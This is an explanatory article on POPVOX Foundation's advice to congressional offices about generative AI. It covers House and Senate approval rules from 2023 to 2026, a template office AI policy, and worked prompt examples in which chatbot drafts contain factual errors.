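# POPVOX Foundation's guidance on generative AI for congressional offices

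## POPVOX Foundation and the rules for AI in Congress

POPVOX Foundation is a nonpartisan American nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology better. Most of its staff once worked for Congress. Since 2023 it has advised offices in the House of Representatives and the Senate on generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. It publishes short guides, sample prompts and a template for an office's own AI rules, trains staff in person, and keeps a public web page on what each chamber permits. Aubrey Wilson and Anne Meeker, both former congressional aides, are the guides' main authors.

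The Foundation began in 2021 as an offshoot of POPVOX Inc., a civic technology company that had worked since 2010 to connect constituents with lawmakers. According to POPVOX's published history, the company's team started the nonprofit after concluding that the deeper problem was legislatures' lack of capacity to process what the public sent them. Philanthropy funds the nonprofit's work. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *POPVOX Foundation*, lists $300,000 in general operating support over 24 months from March 2022.

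Wilson arrived in 2023 after serving as deputy staff director of the Committee on House Administration, which directs the chamber's internal procedures. By June 2026 she was the Foundation's managing director, a post Meeker had held earlier. Meeker is a former director of casework, the help a congressional office gives constituents who have problems with federal agencies. She joined the company in 2020 and helped create the Foundation. According to POPVOX, she now works for the company again as director of government innovation.

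Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told House appropriators that staff trust the Foundation because of its "philanthropically funded, vendor-neutral position". This is the Foundation's own description, and it needs slight qualification. POPVOX presents the company and the Foundation as separate organisations, but the company builds tools for lawmakers and shares a name, an origin and now a former managing director with the Foundation. The Foundation has also submitted its own open-source chatbot, which explains Congress to new staff and interns, to the House's reviewers. Neither the link to the company nor the submission suggests that the Foundation prefers one commercial chatbot over another. The submission does give the Foundation a stake in its complaint that the House approves tools too slowly,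 which Wilson disclosed when she made the complaint.

The guides assume some vocabulary, and Wilson's *Deciphering the AI Alphabet Soup* lists ten acronyms for staff to learn. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of generative AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. A prompt is the instruction and material that a user gives a model. A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact. Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that can identify a particular person, such as a name, an address or a case detail. Congressional offices hold a great deal of PII because casework depends on it.

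### Why the advice comes from outside

Each Member of Congress runs a separate office, employs its staff, and decides how much they may use chatbots. Interviewed by Tews (2026) for *Can Congress Use AI?*, Wilson described offices that have adopted AI throughout and others where the Member has banned it.

The staff of the House Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) run the House's technology and review new tools. The staff of the Senate Sergeant at Arms run the Senate's technology and issue its AI guidance. An approved tool is an AI product that one of these technology offices has cleared for official work. An office policy is the set of written AI rules that a Member or committee makes for their own staff, in addition to the chamber's rules.

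Wilson told Tews that the technology offices avoid prescribing how staff should use the tools because they want Members to set the level of comfort. This deference is reasonable, but it means an aide can learn that ChatGPT is approved without learning much about how to use it. The House CAO's AI Center of Excellence might have provided that guidance, but Wilson told appropriators in March 2026 that it had operated without dedicated staff or money. House-hosted training had begun only the month before, taught by Microsoft. A vendor can teach its own product well enough, but House aides have four approved chatbots and need help comparing them, and a vendor is less obviously the right party to do that.

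The Washington Examiner named POPVOX Foundation among the outside groups that stepped in. In the same testimony, Wilson asked for $1 million to set up an independent House office, initially with six staff, to provide training, office hours and practical resources. Such an office would take over much of what the Foundation does now.

### The rules from 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 the House had only 40 licences for ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. In June the CAO set limits for the whole chamber. Szpindor (2023), in *Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data*, told staff that they could use no other LLM and could use this one only for research and evaluation. Offices could experiment with it but not make it part of their regular workflow. They had to turn on privacy settings that kept their chats out of the saved history and the model's training,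 and they could not paste in any block of text that was not already public. That last condition alone ruled out most of what an office would want help with, such as an unfinished speech. Axios reported the rules in *Scoop* (2023) after obtaining a copy of the memo, and reporters have learned of later rules in much the same way.

The Senate's equivalent, the Sergeant at Arms' *Conversational AI Services Available for Research and Evaluation*, is undated, but its file stamps suggest December 2023. It covered three chatbots, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing AI Chat. The Sergeant at Arms' staff had rated each a moderate risk if users followed certain controls. As in the House, the two main conditions were that staff use the tools only for research and evaluation, and only with non-sensitive data. The accompanying advice was more pointed, telling staff to treat the tools like public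 websites, to expect neither privacy nor accuracy, and to remember that a series of prompts can cumulatively give away information.

Around the same time, the CAO was already discussing whether to let House staff use ChatGPT in ordinary work. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) traces the House's later guidance to a private bipartisan meeting of about 150 chiefs of staff in 2024. The policy followed on 19 September 2024. In *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024), the Committee on House Administration and the CAO called it a foundation to build on as the technology changed, and invited all House staff to propose tools. A month later, the Committee on House Administration (2024) outlined the contents: principles for responsible use, lists of permitted and prohibited uses, data protection, a procedure for reviewing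 new tools and an inventory of the House's AI uses. The rules package for the Congress that opened in January 2025 called for further work on AI, with guardrails drawn from the policy, officially designated HITPOL 8. The passage, reprinted in POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*, leaves the choice to the offices, with the principles guiding them "if they choose to incorporate this technology".

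In 2024 the House banned staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because the CAO judged that it might leak House data to cloud services the chamber had not authorised. Sumability's news digest *House Bans Congressional Use of Microsoft AI Tool Copilot* adds that Microsoft was then planning a version to meet federal security requirements. In the summer of 2025 the House bought 6,000 Copilot licences. According to The Washington Post, officials now saw Copilot as the more secure choice, since the chamber already ran on Microsoft software and the work would stay inside one system. Offices could sign up from January 2026, in theory only if they had their own AI policy. By August about half of the licences were in use, and House officials had extended the deal. It is unclear why more were not in use, but the late start may be part of the reason, as may the availability of rival chatbots that lack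 Copilot's built-in refusal of political requests.

The Senate acted later than the House but went further in allowing AI tools to use its data. In October 2025 it adopted a framework with two tiers of approval, Wilson told FedScoop in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. Tier 1 covers tools for non-sensitive Senate data, and Tier 2 those for official Senate data. The first Tier 2 approvals came in March 2026, for Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces the notice in full. Every Senate employee could use Copilot immediately and would receive one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The notice recommends Copilot for routine work such as drafting, summarising, talking points and research, roughly the uses that both chambers had not allowed in 2023.

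### What each chamber allows now

The fullest public accounts of the standing policies behind these approvals are The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, which relied on POPVOX Foundation's review of internal documents, and coverage by The Washington Post, whose reporters obtained the policies. The following description draws on both accounts and the March notice.

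| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved chatbots | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Chat, Copilot Chat |
| Data that staff may enter | Non-sensitive material | Official Senate data |
| Data to keep out | Constituents' personal information and other sensitive material | PII and physical security information |
| Uses that need a manager's approval | Constituent correspondence, a Member's talking points | None publicly known |
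| Prohibited uses | Deepfakes, personnel decisions, finalising legislation | No public list |

A House aide can therefore ask Claude to draft a reply to a constituent if a manager agrees, but must not identify the constituent. A Senate aide cannot use Claude, but can presumably paste an unpublished internal memo into ChatGPT Enterprise if it contains no PII. House and Senate aides working on a joint bill may not have the same tools or rules. The rules are less clear for committee staff with security clearances. Strict protocols already govern classified material, but The New York Times could not establish whether the Sergeant at Arms had given those committees any specific guidance on chatbots.

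An aide who breaks the House rules on AI can lose access to the tools or be fired, and in theory could be fined or imprisoned. But nobody The Washington Post asked could name a case of formal discipline, and most of the staff its reporters interviewed did not know the rules.

The Senate's list had not changed by late September 2026. In *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR that Senate offices had chatbots but were not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about AI safety. The next day, Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, named the same three products as in March and added that the Senate bars agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own), including Anthropic's Claude Code. Chen attributes the bar to a Senate rule against platforms that can independently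 reach internal drives, email or Teams chats. The March notice contains very similar words, but they describe how Copilot Chat works and do not set a rule for other products. Chen's explanation may therefore be an inference from the notice, although the lack of authorisation is well attested.

### The tracker and the case for publication

Most of this history is public because people outside the technology offices published it. POPVOX Foundation hosts the two 2023 notices online, and a news site published the March 2026 Senate notice. The House has published summaries of its September 2024 policy, but neither that policy nor the Senate's October 2025 framework has appeared in full.

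POPVOX Foundation compiles a public tracker, *Where the House and Senate are on Internal Use of AI*, from its own reading of House and Senate documents. *An artificially intelligent congress*, the notes to a Highway to Hill podcast episode, credits the tracker to Wilson. The Foundation had earlier passed on internal rules in *Unleashing Efficiency*, a guide it wrote with the Foundation for American Innovation in about December 2023, which copied its warnings about risk word for word from the House Digital Service's internal guidance. In May 2026, POPVOX Foundation's newsletter, Keeping Pace, listed the tracker beside the two chambers' internal AI pages as a place where staff could check what they were allowed to do.

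Reporters also came to depend on the Foundation's review. In March 2026 they had the one-page Senate notice but not the policies it referred to, so they relied on the Foundation's reading of those. The Post's later reporting partly corroborates that reading. Working from its own copies, the newspaper described the House rules on deepfakes and constituents' information as the Foundation had, and also reported the prohibitions on personnel decisions and on finalising legislation. The Foundation's account of the Senate's two tiers has not been publicly checked in the same way, and what is known of them comes from Wilson.

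Wilson would prefer that the chambers publish the rules themselves. "There's no public list of the tools that are approved," she told FedScoop, or of what approval requires, and without one the public cannot hold the chambers to account or compare them with executive agencies, which disclose much more. Public spending records cannot replace such a list. The company POPVOX searched the Senate's records for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI vendors and found no explicit matches, but it warned that this did not prove the Senate was not using their tools.

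Wilson (2025) also argued, in *Testimony for the Committee on House Administration's Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation*, that the House's approval process is "a black box" to the people who build tools and the Members who want them. Her example was the Foundation's own chatbot, which a congressional sponsor submitted in February 2025 and which the House had neither approved nor refused by mid-December. She pointed out that a year-long review fits badly with a two-year election cycle, and asked that the CAO publish the technology and cybersecurity requirements and the procurement rules. Three months later, she repeated the request to the appropriators and also proposed faster review of low-risk tools, such as minor updates to products that the House has already authorised.

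The case for publication is stronger for outsiders than for staff, who can already read the chambers' internal pages if they know to look. It is weaker for detailed security requirements, which might help an attacker, and a chamber could fairly want to withhold some of them. A list of approved chatbots that several newspapers have already printed seems unlikely to pose the same danger.

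## Writing an AI policy for a congressional office

Both chambers let Members decide much of what their staff may do with AI, so publishing the chambers' rules would not settle what a particular office allows. John Clocker, the House's deputy chief administrative officer, advised offices in January 2024 to adopt internal policies that suited their preferences and tolerance for risk, according to FedScoop's *Congressional offices experimenting with generative AI, though widespread adoption appears limited*. The Senate notice of March 2026, which 404 Media published, makes AI use subject to office policies as well as the Senate's own. House offices are supposed to have an office policy before they sign up for Copilot. The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff, but how many offices have written a policy remains unclear.

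Some offices wrote AI policies early. FedScoop surveyed every member of the House and Senate AI caucuses in early 2024. More than a dozen offices replied, and seven of them were using generative AI. Senator Gary Peters had a policy that allowed it on conditions meant to protect accuracy, constituents' privacy and human judgment. Representative Glenn Ivey's office told staff to use the office's account only for work, check the output and be open with supervisors about using it. Representative Ro Khanna's office simply followed the CAO's guidance.

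POPVOX Foundation published its first guide to writing an office AI policy in 2023 and linked to it from later guides such as *AI Tools for Casework* (April 2024). Its template, *Generative AI Use Policy*, is a five-page form. A chief of staff fills in the office's name and the relevant technology office, adapts the rest, and has each aide sign it. The template is undated, but its file stamp is from July 2025. There is no known later version, although the Foundation may have revised it since.

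### What staff may and may not do

The template forbids four kinds of use:

- **Replacing human judgment** about policy positions or votes, the resolution of constituents' cases, personnel decisions, or the final edit of anything public.
- **Processing PII**, including contact details, financial and health information, immigration status and constituents' case details.
- **Handling classified or sensitive information**, including confidential committee material, unpublished bills, internal strategy, security protocols, office procedures, personnel information and private email.
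- **Creating misleading content**, such as deepfakes, deceptive social media posts, false statements attributed to the Member, or fabricated quotes, statistics and sources.

The rule on human judgment prohibits "replacing" it with AI, so an aide can ask a chatbot for the arguments for and against a bill as long as a person decides the Member's position. The Committee on House Administration had set out the same principle in April 2024 in one of the House's guardrails for AI, which requires people to make any decision with a significant impact. The template is easier to apply than the guardrail because it names the decisions that people must make.

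The ban on fabricated quotes needs more work. Aides have long written press release quotes that the Member never said, and asking Copilot for a first draft of one is not obviously different. An office that wants to allow this could add a rule that the Member must approve a drafted quote before anyone uses it.

An appendix lists the Foundation's recommended uses. Staff can use AI to research policy topics, summarise public documents, draft newsletters and talking points, prepare meeting agendas and training materials, and write guides and template replies for constituents. Some of these uses are hard to reconcile with the prohibitions. Training materials for a new intern would usually describe office procedures, which staff may not enter into AI tools, and the agenda for a strategy meeting reveals some of the strategy. A chief of staff would do well to limit the ban on office procedures to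 those that affect security.

A House office also needs to add two House rules to the template. The template recommends AI for constituent correspondence and talking points but does not mention that the House requires a manager's approval for both. Its prohibitions also omit the House's ban on finalising legislation with AI. Both rules apply even if the office policy omits them, but an aide who had read only that policy would not know about them.

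The template also lists checks for each stage. Before using a tool, staff should confirm that their chamber has approved it, check that the prohibitions allow what they plan to enter, and consider whether the purpose fits the office's goals. While using it, they should leave out anything doubtful, use general examples instead of real cases, and refine their prompts. Afterwards, they should check the facts and edit the text into the office's voice.

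These checks appear under the heading "Best Practices", so it is unclear whether an aide who skips one has broken the policy. In the summer of 2026, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill, including a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". According to The Washington Post, this broke no House rule. Under the template, it would clearly be a failure to check and edit. It would also be a prohibited use if no one made a final editorial decision. An office that intends to enforce the checks should call them requirements.

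### The risks behind the rules

Most of the template's precautions have counterparts in *Unleashing Efficiency*, a December 2023 sheet by the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation. The sheet describes six risks, with an instruction to offices for each, in wording taken from the House Digital Service.

| Risk | House instruction, 2023 | Counterpart in the template |
|---|---|---|
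| Accuracy | Check all factual claims thoroughly | Fact-check all output |
| Bias | Watch for implied bias | None |
| Cybersecurity | Use only established tools and ask the chamber's technology staff about risks | Confirm that the chamber has approved the tool |
| Ethics | Edit drafts heavily to keep the Member's voice | Edit drafts to reflect the office's voice |
| Limitations | Know the tools' limits and explain them to staff and interns | Encouragement to take training |
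| Data protection | Share no internal or sensitive documents | Bans on entering PII and sensitive information |

The template's lack of a line on bias is a real gap, because a summary of a contested bill can be accurate in every sentence and still favour one side, which fact-checking may not reveal. The template also omits the House's warning about copyright, which the House listed under ethics. It is somewhat looser on data protection than the House's 2023 guidance, which told offices not to share drafts of legislation, speeches or press releases. The template names only legislation and recommends AI for editing.

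The foundations' own advice in the 2023 sheet is much shorter. They told offices to learn what their chamber allowed, make a policy and be willing to experiment, as long as they were transparent about using AI and the office's leaders could monitor its use and adjust the policy. The template also encourages experimenting, but it does not require staff to tell a supervisor when they have used AI. It only encourages them to share useful examples with colleagues. Ivey's rule about openness with supervisors would be worth adding, because a manager who knows that a draft came from a chatbot can check it accordingly.

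### Case details without names

Caseworkers may find the rule on PII the hardest to interpret. An aide who wants help with a letter to the Department of Veterans Affairs might type that a widow in a town of 900 people has waited since March for survivor benefits after her husband died of a rare cancer. The prompt contains no name, address or claim number, but many of her neighbours could identify her from it.

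The template lists constituents' case details as a kind of PII but doesn't define "case details." On a narrow reading, the ban covers only details that could identify someone, so the aide could enter a sufficiently vague version of the widow's story. On a broad reading, it covers the facts of any real case, even an anonymous one. The instruction to use general examples instead of specific cases supports the broad reading, as does the advice to leave something out when in doubt.

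The broad reading is also easier to teach, and it restricts the aide less than it might seem to. The aide could still ask for a standard letter about delayed survivor benefits and add the facts by hand, much as the appendix recommends for replies to constituents. But the aide would lose help with the unusual features of a case, where help may be most valuable.

An office that prefers the narrow reading should make clear that removing names is not enough. A reasonable test is whether someone who knows the district could identify the person. The aide would need to apply the test to the whole conversation, since details that are harmless in separate prompts can together reveal who someone is.

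### Sensitive information in the House and the Senate

For a House office, the template's list of sensitive information mostly spells out an existing restriction, because House staff may enter only non-sensitive material. For a Senate office, the template is now stricter than the chamber's own rules, because it predates the March 2026 approval of three chatbots for official Senate data. A Senate office that adopted the template unchanged would bar its staff from entering an unpublished bill or a strategy memo into any of the three chatbots, although the Sergeant at Arms would presumably allow it.

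The original reason for the ban has also weakened. In 2023, the House Digital Service warned that text from a draft bill might reappear in a chatbot's answers to the public. The Senate's March notice, as 404 Media reproduced it, assures staff that anything they share with Copilot Chat stays in Microsoft's secure government environment, under the same controls as other Senate data. The notice does not describe similar protections for Gemini or ChatGPT Enterprise, though the Senate has approved both.

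An office can still have good reasons to be stricter than its chamber. A senator who is drafting a bill to regulate OpenAI may not want the draft on OpenAI's service, regardless of the contract's terms. The ban on unpublished bills is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's teaching, because the sample prompts in the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation's *Fall in Love with AI* (February 2024) concern a bill not yet introduced. A Senate office could replace the single ban with a short list of what information may go into each tool. It should keep the ban on PII, which the Senate still excludes.

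### Detecting a breach

The template makes individuals responsible for the content they "produce, use, and sign-off on". An aide therefore cannot blame the chatbot for an error, and a supervisor who approves a bad draft shares the responsibility. Staff must also report suspected misuse, but the template does not name anyone to receive the report or explain what happens next. It also does not require staff to keep their prompts.

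The Washington Post found that catching AI policy violations in Congress largely depends on staff reporting a colleague or themselves. Reporting by colleagues seems unlikely to catch much. A colleague usually sees the finished memo and not the prompt, so an aide could enter a constituent's medical history without the memo showing it. Reporting also works only if staff can recognise misuse, and Wilson told House appropriators that staff in every training she had delivered on Capitol Hill were unsure what was permitted. One Republican press secretary did discover her assistant using AI against their office's policy, and dealt with it in what she called "a very robust conversation".

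Technical monitoring would only partly help. According to the 2023 sheet by the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, scans of House network traffic suggested that up to a quarter of the chamber's staff were regularly using generative AI. Such traffic can indicate chatbot use, but an office would need to see the conversations to know whether staff had entered PII. It probably couldn't monitor a personal account on a personal phone at all. One Republican aide told The Washington Post that he had exported years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account and was not sure exactly what the rules permitted.

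Under the AI policy that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, developed with her staff in 2026, her office carries out unannounced spot checks. Staff must take AI training, which the template only "strongly" encourages, and may not upload personal information about constituents or the senator. They may use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate "final products" such as floor speeches and public remarks.

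The template lets a chatbot write the first version of a newsletter if a person edits it and makes the final decision. Slotkin's limit on final products instead depends on where the finished text came from, which is harder to establish. If an aide changes every third sentence of an AI-drafted speech, it is unclear whether the speech is still an AI-generated product. But a busy person may approve a mediocre draft simply because it already exists, a problem that her rule addresses and the template's approach can miss. She told the Post that she did not want "absolute schlock" in her memos.

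The spot checks are the more useful idea for other offices to copy, although what Slotkin's inspectors examine is not public. If they read only finished documents, they will find poor writing and invented sources but few privacy breaches. Checking the chat histories of office accounts would reveal more, though staff might then switch to their personal accounts. An office could reduce that temptation by giving everyone an approved tool and responding to an aide's first honest mistake with training.

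### Agents and cloned voices

The template was written for chatbots and does not mention AI agents. POPVOX Foundation discussed agents in spring 2026, in the first issue of its newsletter Keeping Pace. Wilson distinguished embedded agents, which help with one task at a time inside a program such as Word, from autonomous agents, which might manage an inbox and send replies. She wrote that no parliamentary institution had formally approved agents for internal use.

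Wilson presumably meant that neither chamber had approved autonomous agents. Her example of an embedded agent was Microsoft Copilot in Word or Outlook, and the Senate's March notice had already told staff that they might see Copilot as a sidebar in Word and Excel. McDaniel reported that Senate offices still lacked authorisation for the more advanced AI tools in September 2026.

The template allows only approved tools, which would exclude an unapproved agent, but its checks depend on a person reading each answer before using it. An agent that answers constituents' email on its own would send replies before anyone could fact-check them. If a chamber approves such agents, an office will need to decide which actions require a person's consent, and sending anything in the Member's name would be an obvious place to start.

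A harder case in the same newsletter is a bot that Zack Florman, communications director for Representative Laura Friedman, built in his own time with a personal Gemini subscription. It monitors House websites for changes to the floor schedule, alerts staff and summarises bills. Keeping Pace presents the bot as inspiration, yet it closely resembles one of Wilson's examples of an autonomous agent, which monitors a docket and sends alerts about new filings. The risk seems low because the information is public. Still, the template covers the use of AI tools in an office, and it is unclear whether that includes a tool an aide builds at home and colleagues then rely on at work. A chief of staff should decide this before an aide builds a similar tool that reads the office's email.

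The template covers only deepfakes that staff might make, but the newsletter also covers those they may receive. Callers using cloned voices have impersonated Members of both chambers. Keeping Pace relays the National Cybersecurity Alliance's recommendation that offices agree on a code word known only to a trusted inner circle and ask for it when a caller makes an unusual request, such as for money or sensitive information. If a call seems suspicious, staff should hang up and dial a number stored in their contacts, even if the caller urges them to stay on the line.

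Calling back is probably the more dependable of the two precautions. A code word works only if it stays secret and people remember it under pressure, and an office would have to change it whenever someone who knew it left. Calling back requires no secret, but a junior aide has to be willing to hang up on someone who sounds exactly like the Member. The office policy could help by explicitly allowing this.

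## Using AI for drafting, research and constituent mail

POPVOX Foundation teaches congressional aides to use chatbots well mainly through worked examples, each with a scenario, some tips, a prompt and the chatbot's actual answer. Two collections date from early 2024: the February prompt sheet by the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, and Anne Meeker's April guide for caseworkers, *AI Tools for Casework*. Both use the paid version of ChatGPT for nearly everything. Today's models would probably avoid some of the mistakes in those answers, but POPVOX Foundation's method has changed little since.

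### The recommended method

The guides, the template policy and the newsletter recommend roughly the same steps:

1. Choose a tool that the chamber has approved and the office allows.
2. Remove names and anything else that could identify a constituent.
3. Give the model context, including who is asking and why.
4. State the format, length and tone.
5. Revise the prompt if the first answer is poor.
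6. Check every fact.
7. Edit the text into the office's voice.

Meeker compares the chatbot to a talented junior staffer, and the February sheet compares it to an intern. Both comparisons imply that its work needs checking, although a chatbot's mistakes can be harder to spot than an intern's because its prose is so fluent. For revisions, Meeker suggests asking for a different length or tone, fewer adjectives or several versions. She also suggests telling the model how important its task is, a trick from 2023 that may do little for current models.

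The first issue of Keeping Pace, in May 2026, added two tips. One is to tell the model who you are. Readers can test this by running two prompts in separate chats. In the first, the user asks only what the acronym AGI stands for and what to know about it. In the second, the user is a health policy aide to a Member from Iowa and heard the term in a meeting with a healthcare company.

The newsletter says the difference will be noticeable but does not print the answers. The example is a good one because AGI has two plausible meanings here. It usually stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. In health policy it can also mean adjusted gross income, the tax figure that underlies eligibility for insurance subsidies. Context might lead the model to mention both meanings or to choose the wrong one, so the aide should still check what the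 company meant. Context also reveals information about the office, since Iowa has only four House districts and a few more details would identify the Member.

The other tip is to repeat the key instruction in a complex prompt, most simply by pasting the whole prompt twice before sending it. Wilson attributes this tip to research on model performance. Repeating a short prompt adds very little text, but with a 40-page transcript attached, it would make more sense to repeat only the instruction, after the transcript.

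The last two steps require someone in the office who can judge the answer. Wilson told Tews that many district offices use AI to translate information about federal resources into other languages. An office where no one reads Vietnamese, for example, can't check a Vietnamese translation. Wilson's favourite use, explaining complicated policy in language constituents would understand, is safer because the aide who knows the policy can read the result.

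### A delayed tax refund

Meeker's fullest example takes one case through two prompts. A caseworker has notes from a call with Diane at the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps people with problems at the Internal Revenue Service. The constituent's refund case had been flagged for identity theft and had gone to the wrong unit. Diane had asked for it to be moved to the right queue, which would take a few days, and planned the next call for 23 April. The constituent had meant to spend the refund on elective surgery and was getting calls from bill collectors. Diane said she would look into speeding things up. The notes end with "Probably not a Taxpayer Assistance order yet", meaning an order that can require the tax agency to act when a taxpayer faces serious hardship.

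ChatGPT turned these notes into a more readable paragraph of about 100 words, almost exactly as long as the notes. It kept the dates and the order of events but changed the final note. The caseworker seems to have been recording a guess that the case did not yet call for an order, but ChatGPT wrote that Diane herself had indicated that an order "might not yet be in place".

The second prompt asked for a professional email to the constituent, and the result differed even more from the notes. Diane's offer to look into options became an assurance that she would explore "any available options". The email also included a promise that the office was working towards a "prompt resolution", which nobody on the call had mentioned. It noted the identity theft flag without suggesting what to do about it, and the missing order without explaining what such an order is.

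Meeker's only margin note on the email recommends clarifying or removing something, presumably the sentence about the order. The stronger assurance probably matters more, because someone with bill collectors calling may plan around it. The email matches the summary fairly well, so an aide would have to compare it with the original notes to catch this. Drafting the email directly from the notes would remove one opportunity for the meaning to shift.

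The example also conflicts with the Foundation's later template, *Generative AI Use Policy*, which bans case details and health information. The notes contain case details and mention a planned operation. They also include Diane's name, although Meeker advises removing any names. A stranger would still struggle to identify anyone, because the notes leave out the constituent's name, as Meeker instructs, and mention no town or sum of money.

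As with the widow's survivor benefits, the aide could instead ask for a standard letter and add the details by hand. This might be quicker than cleaning up the notes, and the model couldn't exaggerate Diane's promises because it wouldn't see them.

### Form letters, research and hearing memos

Form letters avoid the privacy problem because they contain no details of a constituent's case. Meeker asked ChatGPT for a courteous reply to people seeking help with a federal agency, with no concrete promises and a link to a privacy release form. The draft didn't guarantee an outcome, but it promised to handle all information "in compliance with privacy laws". Meeker notes that Congress is exempt from most of those laws. The constituent signs a release because the law restricts what the agency can disclose. This error could do more harm than one in a single email, since an office might send the same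 letter hundreds of times.

ChatGPT was also prompted to search the web and write a summary of a Department of Veterans Affairs programme for new caseworkers to read. The answer used the programme's old name, Vocational Rehabilitation and Employment, instead of Veteran Readiness and Employment. Meeker corrected this and the title of the application form, and noted that veterans could apply online. She thought the summary was simplified but a helpful starting point for a manual.

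Her notes don't mention a more serious problem. ChatGPT described an appeals process in which a veteran files a notice of disagreement and then chooses between a Decision Review Officer and the Board of Veterans' Appeals. A new system replaced that process for decisions made from February 2019, and veterans now choose between a supplemental claim, a higher-level review and an appeal to the Board. A new caseworker relying on the summary might notice that the programme name was out of date but would have no reason to doubt the appeals section.

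The guide's sample social media posts have a similar flaw. Meeker gave ChatGPT a blog post about free tax filing and asked for public announcements. Two of the six posts, which the guide does not correct, recommend MilTax to readers in general, although the Defense Department runs it mainly for service members and their families.

For the hearing memo, Meeker used Anthropic's Claude, which neither chamber had approved at the time. She disclosed this, explained that Claude might handle long files better, and told staff to consult their leadership. She asked Claude to summarize a Senate Aging Committee hearing with the head of the Social Security Administration from YouTube's automatic transcript. Claude misidentified the committee as House Ways and Means, even though its memo lists questions from eight senators.

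The guide does not mention this error or comment on the questions that the memo attributes to a Senator Warner. Mark Warner was not on the Aging Committee then, but Elizabeth Warren and Raphael Warnock were, so the transcript may have garbled a name. Meeker advised telling the model to use only the transcript for this task, but her prompt does not include that instruction. It might have prevented the wrong committee name, but it could not have corrected a name that was already wrong in the transcript.

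Using AI for research is safest when staff will discover any errors as they use the answer. Sydney Broome, press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields, told The Washington Post that she had asked Claude for the television stations, newspapers and reporters in a Louisiana city before a town hall there. She then called each one, so she would have noticed a wrong number immediately. A House subcommittee has used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and questions. These suggestions are harder to check, because a list of witnesses can be poor even if everyone on it is a real expert.

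POPVOX Foundation's primer *Understanding AI-Powered Deep Research Tools*, whose file is dated August 2025, covers a newer kind of feature in Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude that typically searches many web pages and compiles a report with references. The references make the report easier to check, but a long report contains many more claims for an aide to check.

### A letter about an unpublished bill

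The February 2024 sheet follows an invented bill, the Try AI in Government Act, from its final draft to constituents' letters about it. The first task is a "Dear Colleague" letter asking other Members to cosponsor the bill. The bill's text is not yet public, so the sheet's instructions are to keep it out of ChatGPT and instead enter five bullet points on what the bill does.

The sheet's first rule is never to enter non-public information, which would seem to include a list of an unpublished bill's effects. The later template bans "draft legislation not yet public", which an office could read as covering only the bill's text. That reading would allow the bullet points, even though they reveal what the Member plans to do. Those plans would not stay secret for long, because the letter goes to hundreds of other offices. A sensible office policy could allow an outline once the Member has decided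 to seek cosponsors, but not before.

The sheet partly acknowledges the drawback of withholding the text when it warns that a model given less information is more likely to fill in the gaps. ChatGPT's letter left out one of the five points, a task force to identify new uses of AI. When the next prompt asked for a one-page summary, ChatGPT included the task force but added a duty to assess the ethics of AI. It also wrote that the bill encouraged the use of AI in public health, transport and security. Neither addition was in the bullet points. Another office could have decided whether to cosponsor the bill based on provisions that did not exist.

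The sheet prints these answers without pointing out the changes, though it tells staff to review and fact-check every draft. For a bill, the aide should check the draft line by line against the bill's text for missing or invented provisions.

The final task is a reply to a constituent who fears AI. The bill is public by this point, so the aide may attach its text. The sheet advises describing the constituent's concerns instead of pasting the letter, which protects privacy but may lose whatever was distinctive about the letter. The prompt asked for empathy, and ChatGPT wrote, "I want to express my empathy for your sentiments". Few Members talk like that, so an aide would need to rewrite the sentence even though it contains no factual errors.

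One Democratic aide told The Washington Post that his office was exploring giving AI the Member's past statements so that drafts would sound more like the Member. The closer match in voice could reduce editing, but it could also make it harder to notice when a draft states a position the Member has never taken.

### Chatbot text in the public record

The hearing memo in Meeker's guide ends with an offer from Claude to clarify or answer further questions. An aide has to delete such remarks before using the text, which Representative Anna Paulina Luna's aide failed to do with the amendment summary in June 2026.

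The summary appeared on the House Rules Committee's website, and a screenshot spread on social media on 24 June. Griffing (2026) reported in *House Republican Pressed on Accusations She Used AI to Write a Defense Bill* that Luna replied that most staff use AI and that she had told hers to check more thoroughly. She later edited the post to say that her staff had used AI only to check the summary's spelling and grammar. The pasted text suggests that Claude did more, because the words "Claude responded" come directly before a description of what the amendment requires. Luna called it "an AI summary" in another post, quoted in The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*.

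The evidence does not fully support that headline, because the stray text was in the summary, which is a separate document from the amendment. The copy posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) is time-stamped 22 June, two days before the screenshot spread. Luna said that the House's own lawyers draft all bill text and are not allowed to use AI. Her broader claim that no legislation is drafted with AI is doubtful, because a Republican aide told The Washington Post that he writes appropriations amendments with Copilot.

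The office's summary was later corrected, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641* (2026), and the mistake seems to have caused little besides embarrassment. It was also unusually easy to see. If the aide had deleted the two stray words and the time stamp, nobody outside the office would have known to question the summary's accuracy. A colleague who checks the summary against the amendment before filing would catch both leftover text and inaccuracies.

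### Copilot's refusals

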